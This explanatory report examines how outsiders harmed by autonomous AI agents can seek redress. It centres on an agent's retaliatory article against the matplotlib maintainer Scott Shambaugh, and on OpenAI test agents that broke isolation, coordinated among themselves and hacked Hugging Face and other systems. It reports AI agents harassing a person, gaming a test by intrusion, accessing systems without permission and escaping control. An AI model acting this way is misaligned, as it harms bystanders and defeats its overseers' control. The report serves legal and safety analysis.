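# Redress for third parties harmed by autonomous AI agents

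## What a harmed outsider needs in order to get redress

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as buying goods, posting messages or changing records, without a person approving each step. Some of those actions harm people who never asked for the agent's help and may not know it exists. Redress is any process through which such people can contest what happened and have it stopped, reversed or compensated. Courts provide redress, as do banks that return disputed card payments, ombudsmen (independent bodies that decide complaints against organisations, usually free of charge) and panels that settle domain name disputes. Most of these processes begin with a complaint against a specific person or organisation, which someone harmed by an agent often cannot identify.

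### From chatbot to agent

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 prominent agent products, distinguishes agents from chatbots by how they cause harm. Chatbots often do harm when a user acts on their output, for instance by running malicious code that the model wrote, whereas an agent can break into a website itself. To enter the index, a product had to do most of its work with little oversight and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. It had to pursue a broad goal by splitting it into steps, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls on its own. It also had to be able to change something outside the conversation, which is the ability that puts outsiders at risk.

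The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes agents from ordinary applications by their components. An ordinary application built on a language model has the model, instructions and sometimes a memory. An agent adds planning, which means working out a series of steps; tools, which are functions it can call to write to a database or make a payment; and protocols, which are shared formats for exchanging messages with tools and other agents. The tools largely determine how far the effects of a mistake can reach. An agent that can only read its own company's files can do little to a stranger, while one that controls a web browser can do whatever a person at a browser can do. The possible harms IMDA lists include a medical appointment on the wrong date, actions outside the agent's permission, biased choices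 between suppliers or job applicants, leaks of private data, and flooding other people's systems with requests.

Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that a pure chat generally has no third party, so work on training models to behave well has concentrated on the relationship between the provider and the user. That training may fall short once the model can act, because it covers only two parties and there are now at least three. The law also has to adapt to the presence of third parties.

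### The people behind one action

When an employee tells the company's purchasing agent to restock a workshop, the employee is the user and the company is the operator, meaning the person or organisation that sets an agent running and controls its accounts and instructions (some laws say "deployer"). The developer is the company that built the AI model or the agent software. Often different companies build the two, since almost all the products that Staufer and colleagues studied run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and many other firms sell agents built on top of them. A tool provider supplies software that the agent calls, such as a catalogue search. Intermediaries are the bodies an agent must act through, such as a bank or card network that moves the money or, for an agent that publishes things, a host that keeps the page online. One party can fill several of these roles. For example,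 a hobbyist running an agent on a home computer is both user and operator.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a similar purchase, in which an agent places forty bad orders before anyone checks. A clerk who misreads a web page places one bad order, but an agent keeps ordering until someone corrects the page or stops the agent. The loss has at least five joint causes: the vendor's page, the retrieval step that let the page in, the model that followed it, the authority that allowed the agent to order, and the review cycle that let the error repeat. Different people control most of these, and each can blame the others.

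Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, studied the networks of outsourced models, data and software behind AI products. They describe how the firm that deployed a product blames the model's provider, the provider blames the way the firm integrated the model, and the harmed person goes from one support desk to the next. The companies are not always being evasive. Staufer and colleagues note that a company selling software for building business agents cannot foresee every way its customers will use it, while the customers cannot inspect the underlying model.

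In England, at least, a harmed outsider cannot get redress by suing the agent itself. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI Harms under the Private Law of England and Wales*, a legal statement completed in July 2026, covers harms that nobody intended. *AI and liability*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains the statement's reasoning. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be liable for anything. Nor can anyone be vicariously liable for it, as an employer can be for an employee's wrongs, because vicarious liability requires someone else to be liable first. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce found that contract, negligence, product liability and defamation can largely deal with harm from AI, and that England does not need a special regime. But all of these claims are against one of the people behind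 the system, and the claimant has to find that person first.

### Bystanders, counterparties and platforms

A third party is anyone an agent affects who did not start or instruct it. A bystander, such as the software maintainer who was the subject of an agent's hostile article, has had no dealings with anyone behind the agent. A counterparty, such as the supplier that shipped those forty orders, is on the other side of a transaction. A platform is a service whose systems the agent uses or enters. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a badly configured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's interface.

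Some harmed outsiders are better placed to get redress than others. The counterparty has an order, an invoice and probably a contract. The platform has server logs and can try to shut the agent out. The bystander may have nothing except the harm. Contracts among the user, operator and developer are unlikely to help, because a contract divides risk among those who signed it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says that unless the contract covers harm to third parties, the common law provides the outsider's remedy, "if at all". The UK taskforce left open how such contracts affect an outsider's negligence claim when several agents cause the harm together.

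### Six things a redress process has to supply

Any harmed third party needs six things to get redress: notice that an agent acted, a named responsible party, evidence, a forum, a decision, and an enforceable remedy. A claim can fail if any one of these is missing. The list is therefore a fair test of any redress scheme, including those much older than AI.

People need to be told that an AI agent was involved, because they will not look for one if they do not suspect it. Someone whose booking disappears will probably assume that a human cancelled it. Staufer and colleagues studied 30 products and, for 21 of them, found no documented practice of telling users or outsiders by default that an AI was at work. Six of the 30 present themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser does. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, did not identify itself. Bystanders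 do not have engineers studying web traffic, as Amazon does, so they are less likely to notice an undisclosed agent.

A victim who knows that an agent caused the harm still has to find out whose agent it was. Seven of the 30 products publish stable identifiers that a website can check, but these identify the product, not the customer running it. Chocron and colleagues explain that the victim holds the messages, account names and network traffic, while the company hosting the model holds the logs tying each session to a customer account. Neither can match its records to the other's. Even Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, contained a break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026 before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI. Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators with legal powers can match the records for individual incidents, but they worry about the volume of incidents.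 For a bystander with a modest loss, the cost of even one investigation may be too high.

A name is useful only if there is also a rule about who is responsible for what. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent or control the risk. The agent's provider would be responsible when the agent exceeds its permission or the required logs are missing, the account holder for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding warnings, and the host platform for carelessness in basic security. This division is sensible among insiders, but an outsider cannot tell an agent that exceeded its instructions from one that obeyed them, so the harmed person may not know which party to name.

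A harmed outsider needs evidence, but operators and developers hold nearly all of it. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that when logs are missing or self-serving, a court could count this against whoever controlled the logging, or shift the burden of proof to that party. This would give operators and developers a reason to keep good records. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) suggests that an affected third party may need to know only which action involved them, what authority was claimed for it, which organisation is responsible and how to seek a correction. It warns against logging everything, since a full trace also contains other people's private data.

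A harmed outsider needs a forum, which is a body that will hear the complaint. Outsiders often can't get a hearing because help desks exist for customers, and a form that requires an account number excludes anyone without one. Someone with authority must then decide the complaint by looking at the evidence and giving an answer in time for it to matter, which a feedback form doesn't guarantee. Finally, someone must be able to carry out the decision, whether by pulling the money back, removing the page or enforcing a judgment against a company's assets.

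Past incidents suggest that harmed people seldom get this far. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 incidents that a public repository had recorded before December 2024. The incidents involved AI of every kind, not agents in particular. The party responsible made a public statement in 51 per cent of them. Some form of remedy followed in 15 per cent, but that category includes fines and other penalties, which usually don't compensate the victim. Only 6 per cent of incidents involved compensation. People harmed by a system they had not been using started legal action in 27 incidents and initiated almost no other responses. These figures are rough because the repository draws mainly on public sources such as news articles, so it will miss private settlements, and because a language model did most of the classification. The model matched human coders on 87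 per cent of the actions in a test sample.

### Stopping, correcting, paying and preventing

The word "remedy" covers several responses to harm, which Hopkins and colleagues sort into four kinds. Recourse halts the harm. Repair corrects it, with the aim of returning the harmed party to their earlier state. Reparation compensates for it. Prevention deals with the risk before any harm occurs. (Other writers use "recourse" for the steps a person can take to reverse an automated decision.) In the case of the forty mistaken orders, recourse would be switching the agent off, repair would be taking the goods back and returning the money, reparation would be paying the supplier for wasted shipping, and prevention might be a limit on repeat orders. Lawyers and payment firms often call this kind of repair "reversal."

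In their account, whether any of these happens depends on two conditions, consensus and achievability. Consensus means that the people whose cooperation is necessary agree to the remedy or are effectively compelled to accept it. Achievability means that the remedy is physically, technically and legally possible. If a host refuses to delete a false article, consensus is missing. Making readers forget the article is not achievable, whatever the host does. The six steps above mostly address consensus, since a binding decision backed by enforcement can take the place of agreement. They cannot make an impossible repair possible, so in those cases the harmed person has to seek money instead.

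Hopkins and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a hypothetical example from medicine. A company updates its speech-to-text software, which improves overall but gets worse at recognizing a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents dictate. The transcripts feed a second company's tool for estimating the risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The estimates become less accurate, doctors respond more slowly to some high-risk patients, and several hospitals stop using the sepsis tool. A hospital can stop the harm by switching the tool off, but it cannot fix the fault in the speech software, and a replacement tool that reads the same transcripts may go wrong in the same way. The speech company may never find out that its update caused the harm.

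Which condition for redress fails depends on who owns the software components. If one firm owns them all, it can fix the problem fairly easily, but it has little incentive to admit fault or pay, and the hospital may have to give up the whole bundle to get rid of one part. If independent firms own them, the hospital can switch suppliers and, if someone can trace the cause, sue the right one, but the firms may not know of each other's existence. In either case the patient, who chose none of the software, can do little except seek damages.

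### What public documents about agents reveal

Shi and DiFranzo tried to measure how much of this machinery is publicly visible. They collected 63 public documents about agents from 2020 onward, made up of 46 research papers and 17 other items such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each document, they recorded whether a given function was clearly present, partly described, unclear or absent.

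| What the documents describe | Clearly present | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent uses | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| A pause or check before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Recovery (undoing or repairing an effect) | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to contest the action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Recovery counted only if it offered a way to undo, pause, compensate for or repair an effect on the outside world, so retrying a failed task did not count. Contesting counted only if it led to a review or a remedy. Many documents in the large "partial" column mention human review or rollback without specifying when the review happens or which effects can be undone. The only clear case of contestability came from a paper on designing contestable AI in general, not from a description of a working agent.

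These proportions do not carry over to agents at large because the researchers purposively chose documents with enough detail about running agents to be worth coding. A document also had to describe at least one mechanism through which the agent acts, which partly guarantees the high score for tools. Research papers about new coding agents, by contrast, have no particular reason to describe a way to make complaints. One person did the primary coding, and there is no completed second coding to compare it with, which matters most for borderline calls between "partial" and "unclear".

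The comparison between third-party effects and contestability is more reliable, because the entry rule did not favour either. At least 29 of the 30 documents that clearly describe effects on outsiders give no clear account of how an outsider could challenge them. But the audit covers only what is publicly visible, so it could miss a refund team, rollback tools or an appeals procedure that appears only in a company's internal manuals or terms of service. A documented control may also not work in practice. Shi and DiFranzo sketch a different kind of study that could test whether such controls exist and work. Researchers would interview people affected by agents they never instructed, audit what happens to complaints, and record whether those people received notice, found the responsible provider and obtained a correction.

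## An agent's published attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun published an article of about 1,100 words attacking Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh, who had never instructed the agent, documented his attempts at redress for the harm in unusual detail. He wrote four accounts as events unfolded, beginning the next day with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026).

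### From rejected code to apology

Matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month, and volunteers such as Shambaugh review the changes that outsiders propose. After a surge of poor AI-written code, the project began requiring each change to have a human contributor who could show that they understood it. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it to work from their own computers.

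The agent proposed a small speed improvement in response to an issue that the maintainers had reserved for beginners. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself and spent longer writing it up than the change would have taken, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. He closed the agent's request.

Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), a second post on the agent's website, describes what the agent did next. It searched Shambaugh's record, found at least seven performance changes he had made, and contrasted his 25 per cent speed-up with the 36 per cent it had measured for its code. It then wrote the article, put it on a site hosted by GitHub, the platform where matplotlib's volunteers work, and linked to it under the closed request. The second post describes the article as a "permanent public record". The article accused Shambaugh of prejudice, hypocrisy and insecurity. According to Shambaugh,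 it also presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the web.

Within about two days the agent posted an apology. Its operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

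### How much the operator did

Shambaugh used GitHub's public records to plot the agent's activity. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the article eight hours in. One person could not have kept that up by hand, but someone could still have given the agent an instruction shortly before it published the article.

The operator denied doing so in the statement that Shambaugh reproduced, but the central denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests a missing "not". The operator described setting the agent up to find projects, submit code, answer comments and blog often, and then supervising it with replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After the article drew criticism, the operator told the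 agent to act more professionally. The operator had also switched among models from several providers, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the article appeared.

The operator also released the file that set the agent's personality. Written in plain English, it described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to stand down when it was right, to champion free speech, and not to be an "asshole". Shambaugh found none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

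He estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction. The research and long posts came too fast for a person working by hand, and their style differed from the operator's misspelled prose. The agent made no further attacks, whereas he would have expected a troll to continue. The article also stayed up after the apology, which suggested that nobody was monitoring the site. If the agent did act without direction, he could not tell whether the operator had written a combative personality file or the agent had gradually rewritten the file itself, as OpenClaw allows.

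Shambaugh gave 20 per cent to the possibility that the operator ordered or approved the attack. Nobody could verify the operator's story, the only logs were GitHub's, and the operator could have messaged the agent at any time during the 59 hours. The operator may also have had a financial motive, since somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story spreading, though Shambaugh suspected unrelated opportunists. He gave the last 5 per cent to the possibility that a human had posed as an agent. No attack of this kind had happened before, and a Tsinghua University study had estimated that people posing as bots produced 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

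Some readers doubted that the agent acted alone. One commenter on *Malicious AI* (2026), a post on the security expert Schneier's blog, objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog thought the article's tone differed too much from that of the agent's other posts, and suspected that an operator was role-playing through the agent and took the rejection personally. The activity log is good evidence against a wholly human author. It is much weaker evidence on whether the agent was unsupervised or following a one-line instruction, so the estimate of 75 to 20 may be overconfident.

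Shambaugh thinks the distinction matters little to the public, because personal attacks have become easy to produce either way. However, the operator's liability for defamation would depend on it.

### What Shambaugh tried

He never sued. His requests and their results were as follows.

| What he did | What came of it |
|---|---|
| Published a rebuttal the day after the article | Gave readers his side; he judged that it had worked "for now" |
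| Asked for help analysing the agent's activity | Robert Lehmann, a reader, showed him how to extract the data, which produced the 59-hour record but no name |
| Appealed to the operator to come forward, anonymously if they wished | The operator did, anonymously |
| Asked the operator to shut the agent down | The agent stopped its activity on GitHub |
| Asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account | No reported answer |
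| Asked the news site Ars Technica to correct quotations it had attributed to him | A retraction and an apology within days |

Shambaugh's rebuttal did the most for his reputation, but few victims could have matched it. He already knew how OpenClaw agents worked, had removed his personal details from data brokers' lists, and had hours free that same day to write. Even so, his impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where people had linked to its article rather than his.

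The Ars Technica request concerned a separate harm. While covering the story, the site published quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. It withdrew the article, and the reporter took responsibility. Shambaugh cites this as an example of accountability working, since the publication had a name, editors and a reputation to protect. He had nobody comparable to complain to about the agent.

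The agent's article apparently never came down. Shambaugh noted that it had stayed up after the apology, and madewithlove's *Bots and Boundaries*, an undated essay from a software company, says that the posts "are still up". Neither The Decoder nor the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026), a public record of the case, mentions a removal. The operator, who had posted a statement to the same blog, could probably have deleted the article, but Shambaugh does not describe asking for its removal. He wanted GitHub to preserve the account as evidence, and deleting the whole account would have destroyed both the attack and the record of it.

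Deleting the post would also have come too late to undo everything. *The bot that bit back* (2026), from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, notes that search engines had already indexed the post and journalists had reported on it. Shambaugh worried that a future employer's AI system might find the post while screening his job application and report him as a bigot.

### Where the six steps failed

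Shambaugh knew that an agent was involved. He told Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that he had been lucky because the agent's website identified it as an AI and its writing was obviously not human. madewithlove argues that the posts did their damage by passing as human and that a clear label would have changed how people read them. But the agent complained in its article that a maintainer had turned away an AI agent, and many readers still took its side. Disclosure helped Shambaugh understand the attack, but it did not prevent the attack or persuade everyone to discount it.

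Shambaugh never learned the name of the person responsible for the agent. No agent ID connected its GitHub account, crabby-rathbun, to a person. He found clues to the operator's location and demographic but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt. According to Gizmodo's *Amid AI Agent Boom, the Tech Industry Makes It Clear*, Moltbook later adopted terms, after Meta bought it, that make users personally responsible for their agents. Such terms would not have identified the operator either.

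Shambaugh had plenty of evidence about what the agent did in public but little about why. He had no access to the prompts, the earlier versions of the personality file or the models' logs, and several companies held the logs. He asked for the file's full history, but the operator released one version and claimed not to know when some of its lines had appeared.

Shambaugh could reply on his own blog, but nobody there could rule on the dispute. GitHub hosted the article and could have acted, but his only reported request to it was to keep the account. So nobody with authority over the operator ever decided whether the article was unfair or false. The agent stopped only because the operator chose to switch it off. If the operator had refused, Shambaugh would have had no decision to enforce.

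### What a defamation claim would have needed

A court could have heard a defamation claim from the maintainer and ruled on it. It is unclear which country's law would apply because the operator's whereabouts are unknown, but American law is a reasonable guide because GitHub is an American company. Under American law, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them, was at fault, and harmed their reputation.

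The operator is the obvious defendant, since the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* treats it as settled that the law attributes an agent's actions to its owner. Other defendants look less promising. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute, generally protects hosts such as GitHub from liability for what their users post. To sue a model's developer, the maintainer would have to establish which developer was responsible, as the operator had used models from several, and would also have to prove fault. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI over a false answer from ChatGPT, partly because he had not shown that the company was careless.

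A private person suing for defamation usually has to prove only that the defendant was careless, but a public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. That would be nearly impossible against an operator who never read the article. The operator might argue that Shambaugh had become a public figure through his blog posts and interviews, but most of those came after the attack, and the US Supreme Court has held that defendants cannot turn someone into a public figure through their own defamation.

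If Shambaugh counted as a private person, whether the operator was careless would depend on the facts he gave odds on. An operator who wrote the combative personality file, gave the agent a public blog and told it not to ask before replying took an obvious risk. The case is weaker if the agent rewrote the file itself, especially since Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack of this kind that might have warned the operator. If the operator ordered the article, the agent was just a writing tool and the claim is an ordinary one. Leaving the agent running for six more days looks bad, but courts usually judge fault as of the moment of publication.

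HIIG suggests focusing on responsibility for running a system that can produce such a statement, rather than responsibility for the statement itself. madewithlove similarly asks whether the operator took reasonable care, regardless of anyone's intent. This approach suits an agent that nobody supervised. But American courts are wary of negligence claims that avoid defamation law's protections for speech, so the claimant would probably still have to prove that the article was false.

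The claim looks weakest on falsity. The article's main factual assertion, that Shambaugh closed the request because it came from an AI, was broadly true. The claims that he was insecure and felt threatened are guesses about his motives, which a court would probably treat as opinion. The invented details would support a claim only if they were damaging in themselves. Shambaugh called the article defamatory in February, but in March he told Weiss that he did not think it was libellous, because the untrue parts were not seriously damaging and some of the damaging parts were technically true. He is not a lawyer, but his later view seems the better one.

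Harm would have been difficult to prove too. He had received hostile comments and was reasonably worried about future employers, but he reported no lost job or income. His rebuttal had also limited the damage, which would have weakened his claim.

Falsity would be less of an obstacle for an English claimant, because the defendant has to prove that a statement is true. But the claimant must first show serious harm to reputation, and honest opinion is a defence, so this article would still be difficult to sue over.

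### Unmasking the operator

In many American courts, someone who does not know whom to sue can file a claim against an unnamed "John Doe" and ask permission to subpoena companies that may hold the name (a subpoena is a legally binding demand for documents or testimony). Shambaugh told Weiss that the likely route would start with GitHub disclosing the email address behind the account. The email provider, which he assumed was Google, would then disclose what it knew about that address, and this might lead to a person. Login records can also reveal an internet address, which a further subpoena to the internet provider can link to a subscriber.

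Courts do not automatically grant requests to unmask an anonymous author, because American law protects anonymous speech. In 2001 a New Jersey appeals court, in *Dendrite v. Doe*, set out a test that many other courts have since adapted. The claimant must try to notify the author, identify the exact statements, and produce evidence for each part of the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the author's right to remain anonymous. In 2005 Delaware's highest court, in *Doe v. Cahill*, required enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide the case without a trial. The claimant needed this evidence only on points that could be proved without knowing who the author was. The author had posted online about a town councilman's "mental deterioration" and paranoia. The court refused to unmask the author because it thought reasonable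 readers would take the remarks as opinion.

Shambaugh's request could easily have failed for the same reason. The article's speculation about his ego and insecurity resembles the remarks about the councilman, and a lawyer for the operator would certainly have quoted the interview in which Shambaugh said the article was not libellous. An anonymous human author of the same article would have had the same protection, so this difficulty is not specific to AI.

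Even with the court's permission, Shambaugh might not have been able to identify the operator. The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, set up to keep personal data from leaking. An email address created for the agent may carry no real name, companies delete old login records, and a rented server or an operator abroad would require applications to more courts. A successful search would identify only an account holder, and Shambaugh would still need the prompts to show what that person had told the agent to do. The operator's public statement would help, since in it the operator admits to running the agent and letting it respond as it liked.

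Each stage costs money, and Shambaugh could show little financial loss to recover. He told Weiss that taking a couple of years to get someone into court is too slow when agents can cause harm so quickly. Many American states also allow only one year from publication to sue for defamation, so the deadline there for a claim over the February 2026 article is in February 2027.

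## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face: the victim, the state and the courts

Unlike Shambaugh, who never found out who was behind the agent that attacked him, Hugging Face knows that OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. OpenAI has admitted this, published a report about it and could easily afford to pay for the damage. Almost five months later, there is no public sign that Hugging Face has received any money.

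### How the break-in came to light

OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased models could hack. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. Hugging Face's logs record about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026).

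By its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without naming an attacker, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly tied it to one of its own model evaluations. The evidence was split between Hugging Face's logs and OpenAI's transcripts, in the way Chocron and colleagues describe.

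Few victims would have learned so quickly whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face has engineers who read logs, and OpenAI was running agents it had built itself. If one of OpenAI's customers had been running them, someone would also have had to identify that customer, which agent IDs are supposed to make routine.

### Three months without notice: the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear about it until September. The press reported it on 23 September, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*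 (2026). For about three months, the people responsible for the portal had no reason to check what the agent had read, save the relevant logs or warn anybody.

Data breach laws are little help here. Australia's Privacy Act requires the organisation that holds personal information to notify the people affected, which it can't do until it knows about the breach. Most such laws work this way, because the intruder is normally a criminal who won't come forward. An AI company whose agent has broken in somewhere could do so, but these laws generally don't require it to. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report certain incidents within 15 days, but to a state emergency office rather than the victim, and a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone.

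OpenAI has since warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. California alleges that some of those agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. Those employees will probably hear about it only if OpenAI tells their employer and the employer tells them.

### Three attempts at redress and one unused claim

Hugging Face, the state of California and a nonprofit have each tried a different route. The table also includes a lawsuit that Hugging Face could bring but has not.

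| Route | Who may use it | What it can produce | What reaches Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public demand to OpenAI, July | Anyone | Whatever OpenAI agrees to | Published reports; no reported money or computing |
| Suit by the nonprofit LASST, 29 September | A private party that lost money or property through an unfair practice | An injunction; the return of money OpenAI took | Some protection against a repeat |
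| California's suit, 16 November | The Attorney General and some other public prosecutors | An injunction; an order to end the hazard; penalties; surrender of gains | Some protection against a repeat |
| Hugging Face's own suit, not brought | The owner of the computers or data | Compensation, an injunction and legal fees | All of it |

### Hugging Face's demands

In late July Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the agents' complete activity records so that any researcher could study them, and to provide "$100 million worth of computing power" to help Hugging Face's community build cyber defences (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). By 27 July OpenAI had agreed to neither request.

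OpenAI partly met the demand for records. On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis based on transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the two groups to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The investigators pointed out gaps in the material, and in mid-August OpenAI supplied a fuller set, which METR said made the report much stronger. Delangue had asked for everyone to see all the records, but only selected investigators saw the records of that one week. OpenAI is not reported to have agreed to supply the computing power.

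A public demand needs no lawyer, but its success depends on the other side's goodwill or embarrassment. Hugging Face, unlike most victims, had some leverage because AI researchers rely on it and the story was already in the news. Its demand for $100 million looks more like a request for a public gesture than a claim for compensation, because the sum has no obvious relation to what the break-in cost and shared cyber defences would benefit the platform's users as much as the company.

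### The nonprofit's suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit based in New York, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. It argues that the break-in violated California's computer crime statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. Only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data can sue under that statute, so LASST sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a business practice that breaks another law as unfair competition.

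A private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. This is a weak claim of injury, but it may be enough. In 2023 California's Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent at least 200 hours responding to one of Aetna's policies. OpenAI will probably reply that LASST gives briefings on AI safety anyway.

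Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation. The order would also cover OpenAI's agents. LASST is not seeking damages, which the Unfair Competition Law would not allow. Under that law, a court can order a defendant to return money it took through the unfair practice, but OpenAI took no money from LASST or Hugging Face.

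That order would largely repeat existing law, but breaking it would be contempt of court, which a judge can punish without a new lawsuit. The word "knowingly" weakens the order. OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face attack while it was happening, so a second, similar attack might not break the order. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and its rivals to change how they develop models.

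OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for its rogue systems. On 12 November four other nonprofits, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund, filed a similar suit with some of the same lawyers. They too want only an injunction, but against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. Their examples include a false report that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police.

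### California's suit

Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He does not have to show that the state lost anything, because the Unfair Competition Law lets public prosecutors sue on behalf of the people of California. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mainly alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising that it tested its models under strict control, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights the whole community shares.

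A nuisance claim fits a polluted river more easily than a break-in at one company's private servers, which may be why Bonta stresses the wider pattern. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that agents made about 17,000 edits to the German site DseWiki and uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public code repository, which closed to new registrations for several days in May. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified. He added that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

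The state wants an injunction, an end to the nuisance, the restoration or surrender of money, and up to $2,500 for each violation. Judges have wide discretion over what counts as one violation. If each of the 80 losses of control counts once, the maximum is $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If each of the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face counts, the maximum is $44 million. In deception cases, courts have sometimes counted the misleading messages or the people who received them. Counting that way would produce a far larger figure because OpenAI has so many users.

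Hugging Face is unlikely to see any of this money. Penalties go to public funds, and a restoration order returns money to people who paid it to the defendant, but Hugging Face paid nothing to the defendant. A nuisance order can make defendants pay to remove a continuing hazard, as when California courts made paint companies fund the removal of lead paint from old houses, but it does not refund what victims have already spent. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) points out that the hacked company pays for the cleanup. Bonta himself objects to this, arguing that people who rely on the internet should not "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments, and his suit might spare future victims such costs.

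A lawsuit could still help with evidence. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. A judge can order fuller disclosure, and other claimants could use whatever became public.

### The claim Hugging Face has not brought

Under the computer crime statute, Hugging Face has three years to sue for compensation, including the reasonable cost of checking whether the intruders had altered anything. Whitmer called it "the obvious potential plaintiff" and attributed its inaction to "structural reasons". One plausible reason is that Hugging Face cares more about good relations with the companies whose models it hosts than about recovering its cleanup costs, in which case its right to compensation is of little practical use.

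Hugging Face would also have to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". This would be fairly easy if human employees had broken in, because the law generally treats what employees do and know in the course of their work as the company's own. An employer can be liable even for conduct it forbade, if the employee was trying to do the assigned job. The agents fit this pattern well. They broke in to do better on a test OpenAI had set them, and LASST, drawing on METR's findings, says that some of them described the conduct in their written reasoning as "out of scope and unethical".

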